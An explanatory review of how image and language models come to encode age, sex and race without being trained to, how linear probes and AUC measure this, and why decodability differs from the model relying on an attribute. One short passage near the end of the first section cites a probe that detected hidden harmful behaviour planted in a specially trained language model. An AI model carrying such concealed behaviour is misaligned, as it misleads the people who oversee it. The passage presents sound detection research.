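# Sensitive attributes that AI models encode without being trained to: how they arise, how they are detected and whether they affect behaviour

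## What does it mean for a model to encode something it was not trained to predict?

Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, often hold more information about their inputs than their task requires. For example, a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays computes a long list of numbers before it produces a diagnosis. A second, much smaller program can use those numbers to predict the patient's sex and, less accurately, the patient's race, even though the network was never given either label. Language models can hold similar information about the people who write to them. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) calls this "overlearning", while other researchers say that the model "encodes" the attribute.

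In this literature, a sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as age, sex, race or sexual orientation, that the model was not trained to predict. "Encodes" is harder to define because people use it for several claims that need different evidence.

### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer takes the input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes a new list of numbers from them. Each later layer does the same with the list from the layer before it. Each number in these lists is an activation, and the whole list that a layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input. Training sets the network's weights, which are the constants the layers use in these computations. After training, the weights stay the same for every image, while the activations differ from one image to the next.

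*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines several models, one of which has 1,024 numbers in its last representation before the answer. For each of 14 conditions, the final layer, or prediction layer, multiplies these same numbers by a separate set of weights, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the condition is present. In a language model, each layer computes one list of numbers per token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher also has to choose which token's list to examine, often the last.

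A single activation need not stand for anything a person could name. Nobody can look down the 1,024 numbers and find the patient's age.

### How a probe works

Researchers look for an encoded attribute with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the model's representation. They freeze the trained model's weights and run the model on data from people whose attribute they know. They train the probe on the resulting representations and the known labels, then test it on new people. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes the original model as a function *f* from an input *x* to an answer *y*, and the probe as a second function *g* from the representation *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l* to some property *z*. Training *g* does not use *y*, the answer *f* was trained to predict.

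A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, as a prediction layer does. Glocker's team could therefore make a probe by replacing a disease model's prediction layer with a new one fitted to predict race. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes Alain and Bengio's 2017 work, which introduced the term "probe", as an early and influential example of linear probing.

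A probe has to be tested on people whose scans were not used to train it. CheXpert, one of the two datasets in the X-ray study, has 127,118 scans of 42,884 patients, about three each. Glocker and colleagues kept all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split between training and testing. Otherwise a probe might predict the right label only because it was trained on another scan of the same ribcage.

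As a simplified example, suppose the last representation had two numbers instead of 1,024 and there were six patients, three of them over 60.

| Patient | Group | First activation | Second activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | over 60 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | over 60 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | over 60 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | younger | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | younger | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| F | younger | 3 | 2 | 5 |

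The older patients average (3, 2) and the younger ones (2, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (1, 1), the direction from the average younger patient to the average older one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes detectors built this way. A person's score is the projection of their activations onto this direction, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For patient A, the score is 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5.

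The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. With three older and three younger patients, for example, the AUC is the average over nine pairs, where each pair counts as 1 if the older patient scores higher, 0 if the older patient scores lower, and 0.5 if they tie. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* explains this convention for ties.

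- A (5) beats D and E and ties with F: 2.5.
- B (6) beats all three: 3.
- C (4) beats D and E and loses to F: 2.

The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Either activation alone would have scored 7 out of 9, or 0.78, so in this example the information about age is spread over both activations.

The score of 0.83 is inflated because the same six patients were used to fit the direction and to test it. The inflation is modest in two dimensions. But with 1,024 activations and six patients, some direction will almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only the score on new people is meaningful.

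AUC also differs from accuracy. In CheXpert, 78% of the scans come from patients who identify as White, so a program that labelled every scan "White" would be 78% accurate. Its AUC would be only 0.5, because every pair of scans would be tied.

A poor probe score is harder to interpret than a good one. If the older patients sat at both ends of a line and the younger ones in the middle, no weighted sum would rank them well, but a more flexible probe could tell them apart. Barez and colleagues therefore warn researchers against concluding that an attribute is not encoded because a probe did badly.

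### Four claims

Someone who writes that a model encodes age may have any of the following in mind.

1. **The attribute is present in the input.** Some method could predict it from the raw image or text better than chance.
2. **It is decodable from the representation.** A probe beats 0.5 on new people. "Encodes", used alone, should mean this and no more.
3. **Training made it more decodable.** The probe does better on the trained model than it does without one, for instance on the raw pixels or on the same network before training. The score without the trained model is the floor.
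4. **The output relies on it.** If someone changes or removes the attribute inside the representation, the model's answer changes.

The second claim implies the first, because a network computes its representation from the image and can't add information about the patient that the image lacked. But a layer can rearrange that information so that a weighted sum is enough to extract it, which is why the third claim concerns how easily a probe can read the attribute, not how much information about it there is. The second claim doesn't imply the third, since Glocker's team could predict race better than chance from an untrained network with random weights. The fourth claim doesn't depend on the third either, because later layers can use an attribute that passes intact through an untrained layer.

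Most of the confusion comes from the gap between the second claim and the fourth. Suppose a school photocopies its arithmetic tests before a teacher marks them. Anyone who knows the class can tell from the handwriting who wrote each test, on the original or the copy. So the pupil's identity is present in the input and decodable from the copy. But the teacher only compares each number with an answer key, so the same answers in another pupil's handwriting would get the same mark. If the tests were essays, neat handwriting might earn a better mark. Studying the photocopies can't show whether handwriting affects the marks. To find out, someone has to copy out a test in different handwriting and have the teacher mark it again.

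To run the same experiment on the six patients, suppose the model's diagnosis is the first activation minus the second. The older patients then get 3, 0 and 0 and the younger ones 0, 2 and 1, so both groups average 1. Adding 1 to both activations makes any patient "older", raising the age score by 2, but the diagnosis doesn't change. If the prediction layer used the first activation alone, the same change would raise the diagnosis by 1. The probe's AUC is 0.83 with either prediction layer, so it can't be used to tell which one the model has. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with crosses and circles in two colours. The same two features can separate the shapes with one set of weights and the colours with another, even though shape is irrelevant to colour.

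In real models, researchers add or subtract such a direction while the model runs (steering) or try to delete the attribute from the representation (erasure).

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the information that could be decoded from a system and the part that its later stages use. They give the example of human vision, where researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from many brain regions, but signals in only some of those regions predict how the person will classify it.

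A model can also use information that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, found that a probe could read the count accurately from some final-layer activations, although swapping them no longer changed the answer. It also found that swapping middle-layer activations changed the answer even where probes had recovered little. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores an attribute.

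Decodability is a matter of degree. Suppose the older patients in a hospital's files more often have pacemakers. A probe for age could then score well on new patients from the same hospital by detecting pacemakers. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, uses "strong decodability" only for probes that keep working, without retraining, after someone alters the parts of the input that the property depends on. Few attributes of people are suited to this test, because nobody can change a patient's age, for example.

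### What the labels measure

A probe learns to predict labels, and labels for the same attribute come from different sources. Some people report their own, as the patients in the X-ray datasets did for race. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* rates self-identification as the most valid source for identity categories. But people's self-identification can change. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23% of the people in the "Caribbean" and "African" groups switched category between the British censuses of 1991 and 2001.

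In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) criticise most fairness research in computer vision for reusing image collections without self-reported labels, which leaves researchers to infer race and gender from appearance. Their own collection holds 10,318 images of 1,981 people who consented and described themselves. An annotator's guess records how a person looks to someone else, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) refers only to "perceived" gender. Perceived race may still be a better label than self-described race if the concern is that a model treats people according to how they look.

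The remaining labels are proxies, which can be very inaccurate. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) cites results in which software that infers gender or race from a name had overall error rates between 4.6% and 86%, depending on the tool, and up to 100% for particular groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes a comparison in which every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. Official records can also be wrong. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues cite a study of datasets that assigned race in various ways, including imputation, and misclassified over 80% of self-reported American Indians and Alaska Natives.

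*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) studied African-American English by assigning each of 2.8 million Twitter users the average racial make-up of the neighbourhoods they posted from. The paper calls this figure a "rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. A researcher who infers an author's race from dialect is measuring a way of writing that many Black authors don't use and some authors of other races do.

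Random errors in the labels mostly lower a probe's score, but systematic errors can raise it. For example, if a tool inferred the labels from people's names, and those names appear in the text that a language model processes, a probe can score very well by recovering the name and the tool's rule, regardless of what else the model encodes about the person.

### Why it matters

Privacy is one reason to care. Some systems run the first layers of a model on a person's phone and send only the representation to a server, so that the photograph never leaves the phone. If the attribute is decodable, anyone who has the representation can train a probe to recover it. Song and Shmatikov treat this as an attack, and it works whether or not the model's own output relies on the attribute.

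Discrimination is a separate concern, and it does require the fourth claim. If race is correlated with a recorded diagnosis in old hospital data, a model could use race as a shortcut instead of detecting the disease. Finding that race can be decoded from the model means this could happen, but doesn't show that it does.

The last reason to study these attributes is that researchers can use them to test methods for finding what else models have learned without being trained to, including things that could make them dangerous. A patient's age, for example, is in the hospital's records and the patient can confirm it, so researchers can check a method's results against the answer. Hidden harmful behaviour is harder to check. Barez and colleagues describe a probe, a difference of means like the one above, that detected such behaviour in a specially trained language model with an AUC above 0.99.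 Its builders could compute that figure because they knew which inputs triggered the behaviour, but nobody has such a list for an ordinary model.

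## What do image models trained for other tasks encode about age, sex and race?

### Overlearning in small classifiers

Song and Shmatikov, who coined the term "overlearning", use it only for attributes that are not finer or coarser versions of the model's own labels and are not statistically correlated with them. Without that condition the idea would be trivial, because any model that detects grey hair, for example, will reveal something about age.

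Their cleanest experiment uses UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 face photographs labelled with age, gender and race. They shrank each photograph to 50 by 50 pixels and trained a small network to tell men from women, which it did with 90% accuracy. Then they trained a probe to predict race from the network's last representation before the answer. The probe was a small neural network, so it could use patterns that a weighted sum would miss. The probe was right for 62.18% of the test faces, whereas always naming the most common race would have been right for 42.52%.

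They did the same with six other models, some of them for text or medical records.

| What the model learned to predict | What the probe predicted | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face (UTKFace) | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| Gender, from a face (FaceScrub) | Which of 500 people it is | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from a photograph | Type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% |
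| A person's identity, from a picture of the head | Whether two heads come from the same photograph | 68.50% | 87.95% |
| Mortality risk, from medical records without age | Age, in nine bands | 16.00% | 32.52% |
| The author's age, from a tweet | Author | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| The score, from a review | Author | 15.88% | 33.09% |

Song and Shmatikov use Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1, to show that task and attribute are unrelated. They report 0.035 for gender and race in UTKFace and 0.044 for identity and gender in FaceScrub. The FaceScrub figure can't be right on the usual formula, because each person has one gender label, so identity determines gender and V should be 1. Dividing by the number of people instead of the number of genders gives a value close to the published one. The identity result still holds, because knowing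 only the gender could rule out about half of the 500 people, which would roughly double a success rate of 1.42%. The race result also holds, because the same error would put the true UTKFace value at no more than about 0.07.

Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. The probe's accuracy at predicting race stayed between 60.81% and 61.99% whichever race they had used for training. They take this as evidence that a model can learn to recognise races that are missing from its training data. However, a network trained only on White faces had no differences between races to learn from. A more modest interpretation is that its representation probably holds general information about the shape and colouring of a face, which is enough for a probe to predict race.

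A probe on the raw pixels or on an untrained network would help to decide between these readings, but Song and Shmatikov compare their probes only with guessing. In the closest experiment to such a test, they reused the early layers of the gender classifier in a new network and trained it to predict race from a few photographs. Training on gender helped a little with race. With 2% as many photographs as the original training set, the new network beat one trained from scratch by 4.7 percentage points, and with 10% it led by 2.2 points. For identity, the leads were larger, at 7.0 and 9.4 points.

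### Object classifiers

Many image models start from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as animals and household objects. None of the classes is an age, sex or race. The master's thesis *Quantifying the Extent to Which Popular Pre-Trained Convolutional Neural Networks Implicitly Learn* (Roberts, 2018) tested three of these networks on police mugshots cropped to remove the hair. A simple classifier fitted to their frozen representations of 200 people correctly identified race for 92% to 94% of new faces, sex for 89% to 93%, and which of five age bands the person belonged to for 53% to 54%.

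The figures for race and sex are less impressive than they look, because 77% of the mugshots show African Americans and 84% of the people are men. Networks that Roberts trained from scratch on the same 200 people scored 83.9% for sex, the same as answering "male" every time, and 39% to 43% for age. The frozen representations scored 5 to 9 points higher than these networks for sex and more than 10 points higher for age.

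In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) tested the same three networks on FairFace, a dataset meant to balance race, age and gender. They divided its faces into 126 groups, such as White women aged 20 to 29, and compared the average activations of each group. Activations differed most by age, especially for children under three and people over 70, and less by race. Differences by sex appeared only in the two more complex networks, and mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, when the sexes differ most in hairstyle, make-up and facial hair.

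This ranking rests mostly on group averages. Krug and Stober also trained linear probes to pick the right group out of all 126, but with at most about 115 training images per group, the probes fitted those images and did badly on new faces. A small difference between averages also doesn't show that an attribute is absent. Krug and Stober found little trace of sex in VGG-16, but Roberts's classifier identified sex from the same network with 94% accuracy, ten points above guessing, after training on all 8,170 people in the training set. The two studies also seem to disagree about age, which came out weakest in one and strongest in the other. This must be partly because the mugshots include no one under 16, and infants are the easiest age group to tell apart from the others.

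### Face recognition

A face-recognition network turns a photograph into an embedding, and the system decides whether two photographs show the same person by how similar their embeddings are. An embedding stored to represent someone is called a template. Developers train these networks on identities alone, but *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) treats it as established that the embeddings also encode gender, age and ethnicity.

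They also argue that this is hard to avoid. A person's identity determines their sex, so a template that determines identity also determines sex. Face recognition therefore does not meet Song and Shmatikov's condition that the task and the attribute be uncorrelated.

However, this argument does not guarantee that a probe can predict the sex of new people. Random passport numbers also identify people, but nobody can predict a stranger's sex from one. A probe can work on new people only if the network gives people of the same sex embeddings that have something in common, and whether networks do this has to be tested.

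Image models trained for other tasks usually encode age, sex and race. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from the templates, or numerical representations of faces, produced by two widely used face recognition networks, FaceNet and ArcFace. The classifier was tested on people it had not been trained on. Its results are given as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without an attribute, so that guessing gives 50%. On CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, balanced accuracy for sex was 98.9% with FaceNet and 98.4% with ArcFace. For the label "young" it was 85.5% and 83.6%.

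On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a smaller set that also has labels for race, the results for the two networks differed widely. With FaceNet, the scores were 95.3% for "Black", 95.5% for "Asian" and 97.4% for "White". With ArcFace, they were 63.2%, 66.2% and 73.6%. These lower scores don't establish that ArcFace encodes race only weakly, because its score for sex also fell, from 98.4% on CelebA to 83.9%, although the network was the same. Terhörst and colleagues point to the shortage of training data in the smaller set, and ArcFace's templates probably need more data because they have 512 numbers to FaceNet's 128.

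The high scores also have weaknesses. The labels on the smaller set came from another classifier, and Terhörst's team discarded the 51.7% that were unclear, which left the easier cases. In CelebA, most of the men wear no lipstick, earrings or make-up, so a probe could often identify sex correctly from these alone. Such details are clearly detectable, since hair colour, beards and glasses were among the easiest attributes to predict, even though a recognition system ought to ignore them. The shape of the nose and mouth was harder to predict.

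Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, found a single activation in a face-identification network that predicted gender with over 96% accuracy. Networks trained to predict gender were less than three percentage points more accurate.

What happens to these attributes as a network gets better at recognising people? Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, followed two networks through training. Instead of a probe's accuracy, they used an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They trained a small scoring network *T* on pairs made of a face's features and an attribute value. In real pairs, both came from the same face. In shuffled pairs, the value came from another face. Their measure, which they call expressivity, is

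average of *T* over real pairs − log(average of e^*T* over shuffled pairs),

and they trained *T* to make it as large as possible. If the features reveal nothing about the attribute, real and shuffled pairs look alike and the measure stays near zero.

Both networks had first been trained on ImageNet. Information about age, sex and yaw (the sideways angle of the head) peaked within the first 25,000 to 40,000 training steps and then declined. In one network, expressivity for yaw fell from 1.13 at 25,000 steps to 0.59 at 200,000. Expressivity for age and sex fell only slightly. This makes sense if training discards what varies between photographs of the same person and keeps what distinguishes people.

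At the end of training, age scored highest, then sex, then yaw. Dhar and colleagues interpret this as the attributes' order of importance for recognising people, but they give reasons to doubt it. Age can take many more values than sex, which raises its possible score. Most of the photographs were taken over a short period, so a person's age helps identify them. Another network estimated all the attribute labels, which did not include race.

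*Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) examined networks that identify people by their bodies. Linear probes could predict gender, camera angle and source dataset from the embeddings. The networks that were better at identifying people seemed to retain more of this extra information, which the paper calls paradoxical. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier finding, because that one compares stages of training within a network and this one compares different networks. But it does count against a simple rule that better recognition means less extra information.

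Networks trained to estimate age show less sign of encoding identity. *Position* (2026) tested whether such networks can also recognise faces. With the threshold set so that 1% of pairs of different people were wrongly matched, the age estimators wrongly rejected between 27% and 95% of pairs showing the same person. According to the paper, they performed two orders of magnitude worse than recognition networks.

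That test compared the embeddings directly. When the researchers trained a probe on them with identity labels, the error of one network, which estimates age and gender, fell from 67% to 10% on one benchmark but only from 98% to 92% on another. Two other networks improved less or not at all on most benchmarks. The direct comparison had therefore missed a fair amount of identity information in some of these networks, but even a trained probe recovered little from others.

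### Race in medical scans

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that a neural network can predict a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists generally assume they can't do themselves.

Networks trained to predict self-reported race on three large collections of chest X-rays reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from a different one. For chest CT, networks that distinguished only between Black and White patients reached an AUC of 0.96 per scan, which fell to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from elsewhere. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

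These networks were trained to predict race, and their success shows that the scans contain a signal for it. It doesn't show that a network trained to find disease encodes that signal, let alone uses it. Gichoya and colleagues go further, writing in their discussion that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. They base this on earlier reports of unequal performance, but their own experiments didn't test it. The disease models that Glocker's team probed are more direct evidence about what networks encode after diagnostic training.

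Gichoya's team spent most of the study trying to find out what the signal is. They first tried to predict race without the image, using factors that might differ between racial groups.

- Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55.
- Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 with age added.
- The diagnoses in the patients' records gave at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.64 to 0.65.

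None of these is nearly as predictive as the image. The networks also did well on patients with no recorded disease (AUC 0.94) and on X-rays in which the researchers had clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density (0.94 to 0.96), although some bone may have remained visible. Networks trained on scans from a single hospital or a single type of machine still worked, so it is unlikely that they had only learned which clinics serve which patients. Networks trained on data with equal rates of disease in each group did much worse, with an AUC of 0.75. That could mean that disease contributes more than the other tests suggest, or that balancing the data left too few images to train on.

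The researchers then trained networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps the broad shapes in an image and removes fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. With either filter, the networks predicted race well until the filtering became severe. They performed well even on some high-pass images that the team's radiologists couldn't recognise as X-rays. Shrinking the images had little effect down to 160 by 160 pixels, where the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the result was better than chance. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80.

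Cropping didn't locate the signal either. The team divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares, and removing any one of them made little difference to the networks' performance. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. They did better on the area outside the lungs than on the lungs alone, and best on the whole image.

The signal is spread across the whole image, in both its broad shapes and its fine texture, and nobody has explained it. The tests rule out a single simple cause, such as body weight. They give weaker evidence against a combination of many small differences, which Gichoya's team accept could be part of the explanation.

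The same paper discusses a conflicting earlier result from Jabbour and colleagues, who reported an AUC of only 0.66 for race on a set of 1,296 patients. They had trained their network on other X-rays and then adjusted only its final layers to the new data, which is much closer to probing an existing representation than to training a network for race from the start. The set was small and the estimate uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.79. Still, a signal that a network can learn when trained to find it may be much harder to extract from a network trained for another task.

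### X-ray foundation models

Newer studies test this directly by probing foundation models whose representations hospitals and researchers might reuse for many tasks. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, compared three of these models on chest X-rays of 15,000 CheXpert patients. They averaged the embeddings of each patient's scans and trained linear probes to predict sex, race and age (in four bands). The AUCs below are averages over the groups within each attribute, with each group compared with all the others.

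| Model | Training images | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology, including CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Sex can be decoded almost perfectly from two of the models, and age is easier to decode than race in all three. The figures for race are well below the 0.98 that Gichoya's team reached on CheXpert by training a network to predict race, so these models either lose some of the information about race or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

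The figures for DINOv2 are the most informative. Askari and Golnari included this model, trained on general images, as a comparison for the medical models. Race was more decodable from DINOv2 than from BiomedCLIP, and nearly as decodable as from RAD-DINO, even though RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert. A model evidently doesn't need to specialise in X-rays, let alone in diagnosis, for its representation of an X-ray to reveal the patient's race.

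The results for age and sex were similar on a second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, which has no race labels. BiomedCLIP scored 0.72 for age and 0.94 for sex, and RAD-DINO scored 0.87 and 1.00. Askari and Golnari also tried a small neural network as the probe on CheXpert. It predicted race no better than a comparable linear probe. With BiomedCLIP, the neural network scored 0.68 and the linear probe 0.70, and with RAD-DINO both scored 0.80.

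That agreement doesn't hold for every model. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, probed six models trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with text describing them, in this case mostly X-rays with radiologists' reports. They tried three probes on each model: a linear probe, a small neural network, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar embeddings and assigns the patient the most common label among them. The AUCs for race were as follows.

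| Model | Linear | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Biovil | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Biovil-t | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The neural network detected race in all six models, but the linear probe did not detect it in Biovil, and nearest neighbours barely detected it in five of the six. The result for sex in MedCLIP also depended on the method, with the linear probe scoring 0.59 and the neural network 0.94.

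A simple explanation for the nearest-neighbour result is that the classifier weights every number in the embedding equally, so it detects race only if patients of the same race have similar embeddings overall. If disease, posture and body size account for most of the variation between scans, and race for little, a patient's nearest neighbours will be people who are similar in those respects rather than people of the same race. A trained probe can give more weight to the few combinations of numbers that indicate race. Consistent with this, Sourget and colleagues found only small differences between the average embeddings of Black and White patients, spread over many dimensions.

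For the same reason, plots of the embeddings can mislead. Sourget's team plotted each model's embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. The points showed no clear pattern when coloured by sex, race or age, even for MedImageInsight, though a linear probe could predict sex from that model's embeddings with an AUC of 0.98.

The models that were best at diagnosis did not encode the most about patients. CXR-CLIP had the highest linear-probe score for race and nearly the highest for sex (0.97), but its average AUC for six conditions was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Each diagnosis was made by comparing the X-ray's embedding with the embeddings of short phrases that name a disease. The low AUC may therefore reflect poor matching of images to phrases, and a probe trained on the same embeddings might have detected the diseases.

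## What do language models encode about the people who write to them?

What a language model can encode about its users depends on what they write. A message may contain nothing about its writer, whereas an X-ray always shows the patient's body. A question about removing a wine stain, for example, gives no hint of the user's age or sex. Researchers have got very different results from different kinds of text.

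### Reading a conversation at its last token

A language model computes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, so the list at any layer combines the contributions of all earlier layers.

Chatbots of this kind process text from left to right, so the list for a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's list can depend on the whole conversation, and the model also uses it to begin its reply. Most of the studies below therefore train their probes on the last token's list, usually with a separate probe for each layer.

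### Role-played users

To train a probe, researchers need conversations with people whose attributes they know. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated these conversations by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. The team then looked for these attributes in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They found an internal representation of the person the chatbot is talking to, which they called a "user model".

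The researchers trained two linear probes for each attribute. For the reading probe, they added a prompt about the user to the end of the conversation and took the activations there. Its accuracy was 0.98 for age, 0.97 for socioeconomic status, 0.96 for education and 0.94 for gender. The control probe, built for steering, used activations from the end of the user's own message, and its accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. The control probe is the better guide to ordinary use, because the added prompt may cause the model to infer something it otherwise wouldn't. Its scores are only slightly lower, so the attributes are decodable even when nobody asks about them. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording of these conversations alone predicts the attributes almost as well.

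Chen's team also built a dashboard that uses the probes to display the user model next to the chat, and tested it with 19 people as they talked to the chatbot. After six turns, the dashboard was right 78% of the time. It was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns, when the model had less information about the user.

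In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues extended the work to several chatbots whose weights anyone can download. They report linear directions for the same four attributes in every chatbot. They call the analysis "delicate" because the cues are subtle and other differences between conversations can be mistaken for them.

### From stated identity to names and jobs

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) ran a harder test by training probes on users who state who they are and applying those probes to users who don't. They used four open models: Magistral (24 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 billion), Qwen3 (14 billion) and OLMo2 (1 billion).

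For training, they generated 2,500 short messages in which the user gives their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), spread evenly over the combinations. Another 500 messages, all factual questions or programming tasks, disclosed none of these attributes. They translated a quarter of the messages into ten languages so that the probes wouldn't depend on English words. They fitted a linear probe for each attribute at each layer.

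At the best layer, the AUC across the three attributes was 0.999 for Qwen3, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo2. It exceeded 0.98 for every attribute in the three larger models. The best layer was halfway through Magistral and about four-fifths of the way through Qwen3 and OLMo2. Scores stayed high when users only implied their gender, for example by writing "as a father", and fell only slightly over five or more further turns.

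High scores on stated attributes are unsurprising, because a user who writes "I'm a woman" has put the answer in the text, and a chatbot needs to keep track of such details to respond well. The transfer to indirect cues is more interesting.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti first tested names. They took the 50 most common first names for each sex and the 50 most common last names for Black and for White Americans from US census records, and wrote 25 messages in which a user introduces themselves by each name. In Magistral, the probes separated male from female first names with an AUC of 0.989 and the two sets of last names with an AUC of 0.984.

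An occupation doesn't determine anyone's gender, so the researchers compared the probes' readings for 50 occupations with US labour statistics. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the occupations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
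| GPT-OSS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The direction that separates users who call themselves women from users who call themselves men also puts nurses and nannies at one end and plumbers and bankers at the other. The direction for class is less consistent, and it follows wages closely only in GPT-OSS.

The last test covered 59 items, such as skateboards, opera and beer, which 398 Americans had placed on scales of gender, race and class in an earlier survey. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the pairs of items that the respondents had clearly distinguished and checked whether the probes put them in the same order. For GPT-OSS, the probes' order matched the respondents' for 80.3% of pairs on gender and race and 68.3% on class, compared with 50% for guessing. On class, agreement was close to guessing for music (52.6%) and clothes (51.2%).

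These readings are stereotypes. Reading a nurse as a woman, for example, is right for most nurses but wrong for every male nurse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found similar associations in text used to train such models and report that the readings can influence the career advice a model gives.

### Real conversations

Two datasets of real conversations include users' self-reported demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 conversations in English from 1,220 people in India and the United States, three quarters of which began with a message the researchers supplied. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues trained linear probes on both datasets, using the last token at every layer of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They kept each participant's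 conversations together in either the training set or the test set, as Glocker's team did with patients' scans.

They measured success with macro F1. The F1 score for a group combines precision (the share of people assigned to the group who belong to it) with recall (the share of the group's members that the probe finds), and is high only if both are. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over the groups, so it penalises a probe that ignores small groups. If half the users are men and half are women, a probe that always predicts "male" is 50% accurate but has a macro F1 of only 0.33.

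With every group included, the best probes reached a macro F1 of about 0.4. For Gemma on the Community Alignment Dataset, most scores were below 0.3. Neplenbroek and colleagues then made the task easier by keeping only two groups per attribute, in equal numbers. Some pairs were extremes, such as people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. The best score rose to about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict. Nearly all the attributes could be decoded from some of the later layers, where the probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but none was nearly as clear as in the synthetic conversations.

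A linear probe on a small model might miss information that a stronger system could find, so the same team had Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, read the PRISM conversations and pick a group for each attribute. It answered for 7,481 conversations. The table gives its micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct answers when every conversation gets exactly one label.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group |
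|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
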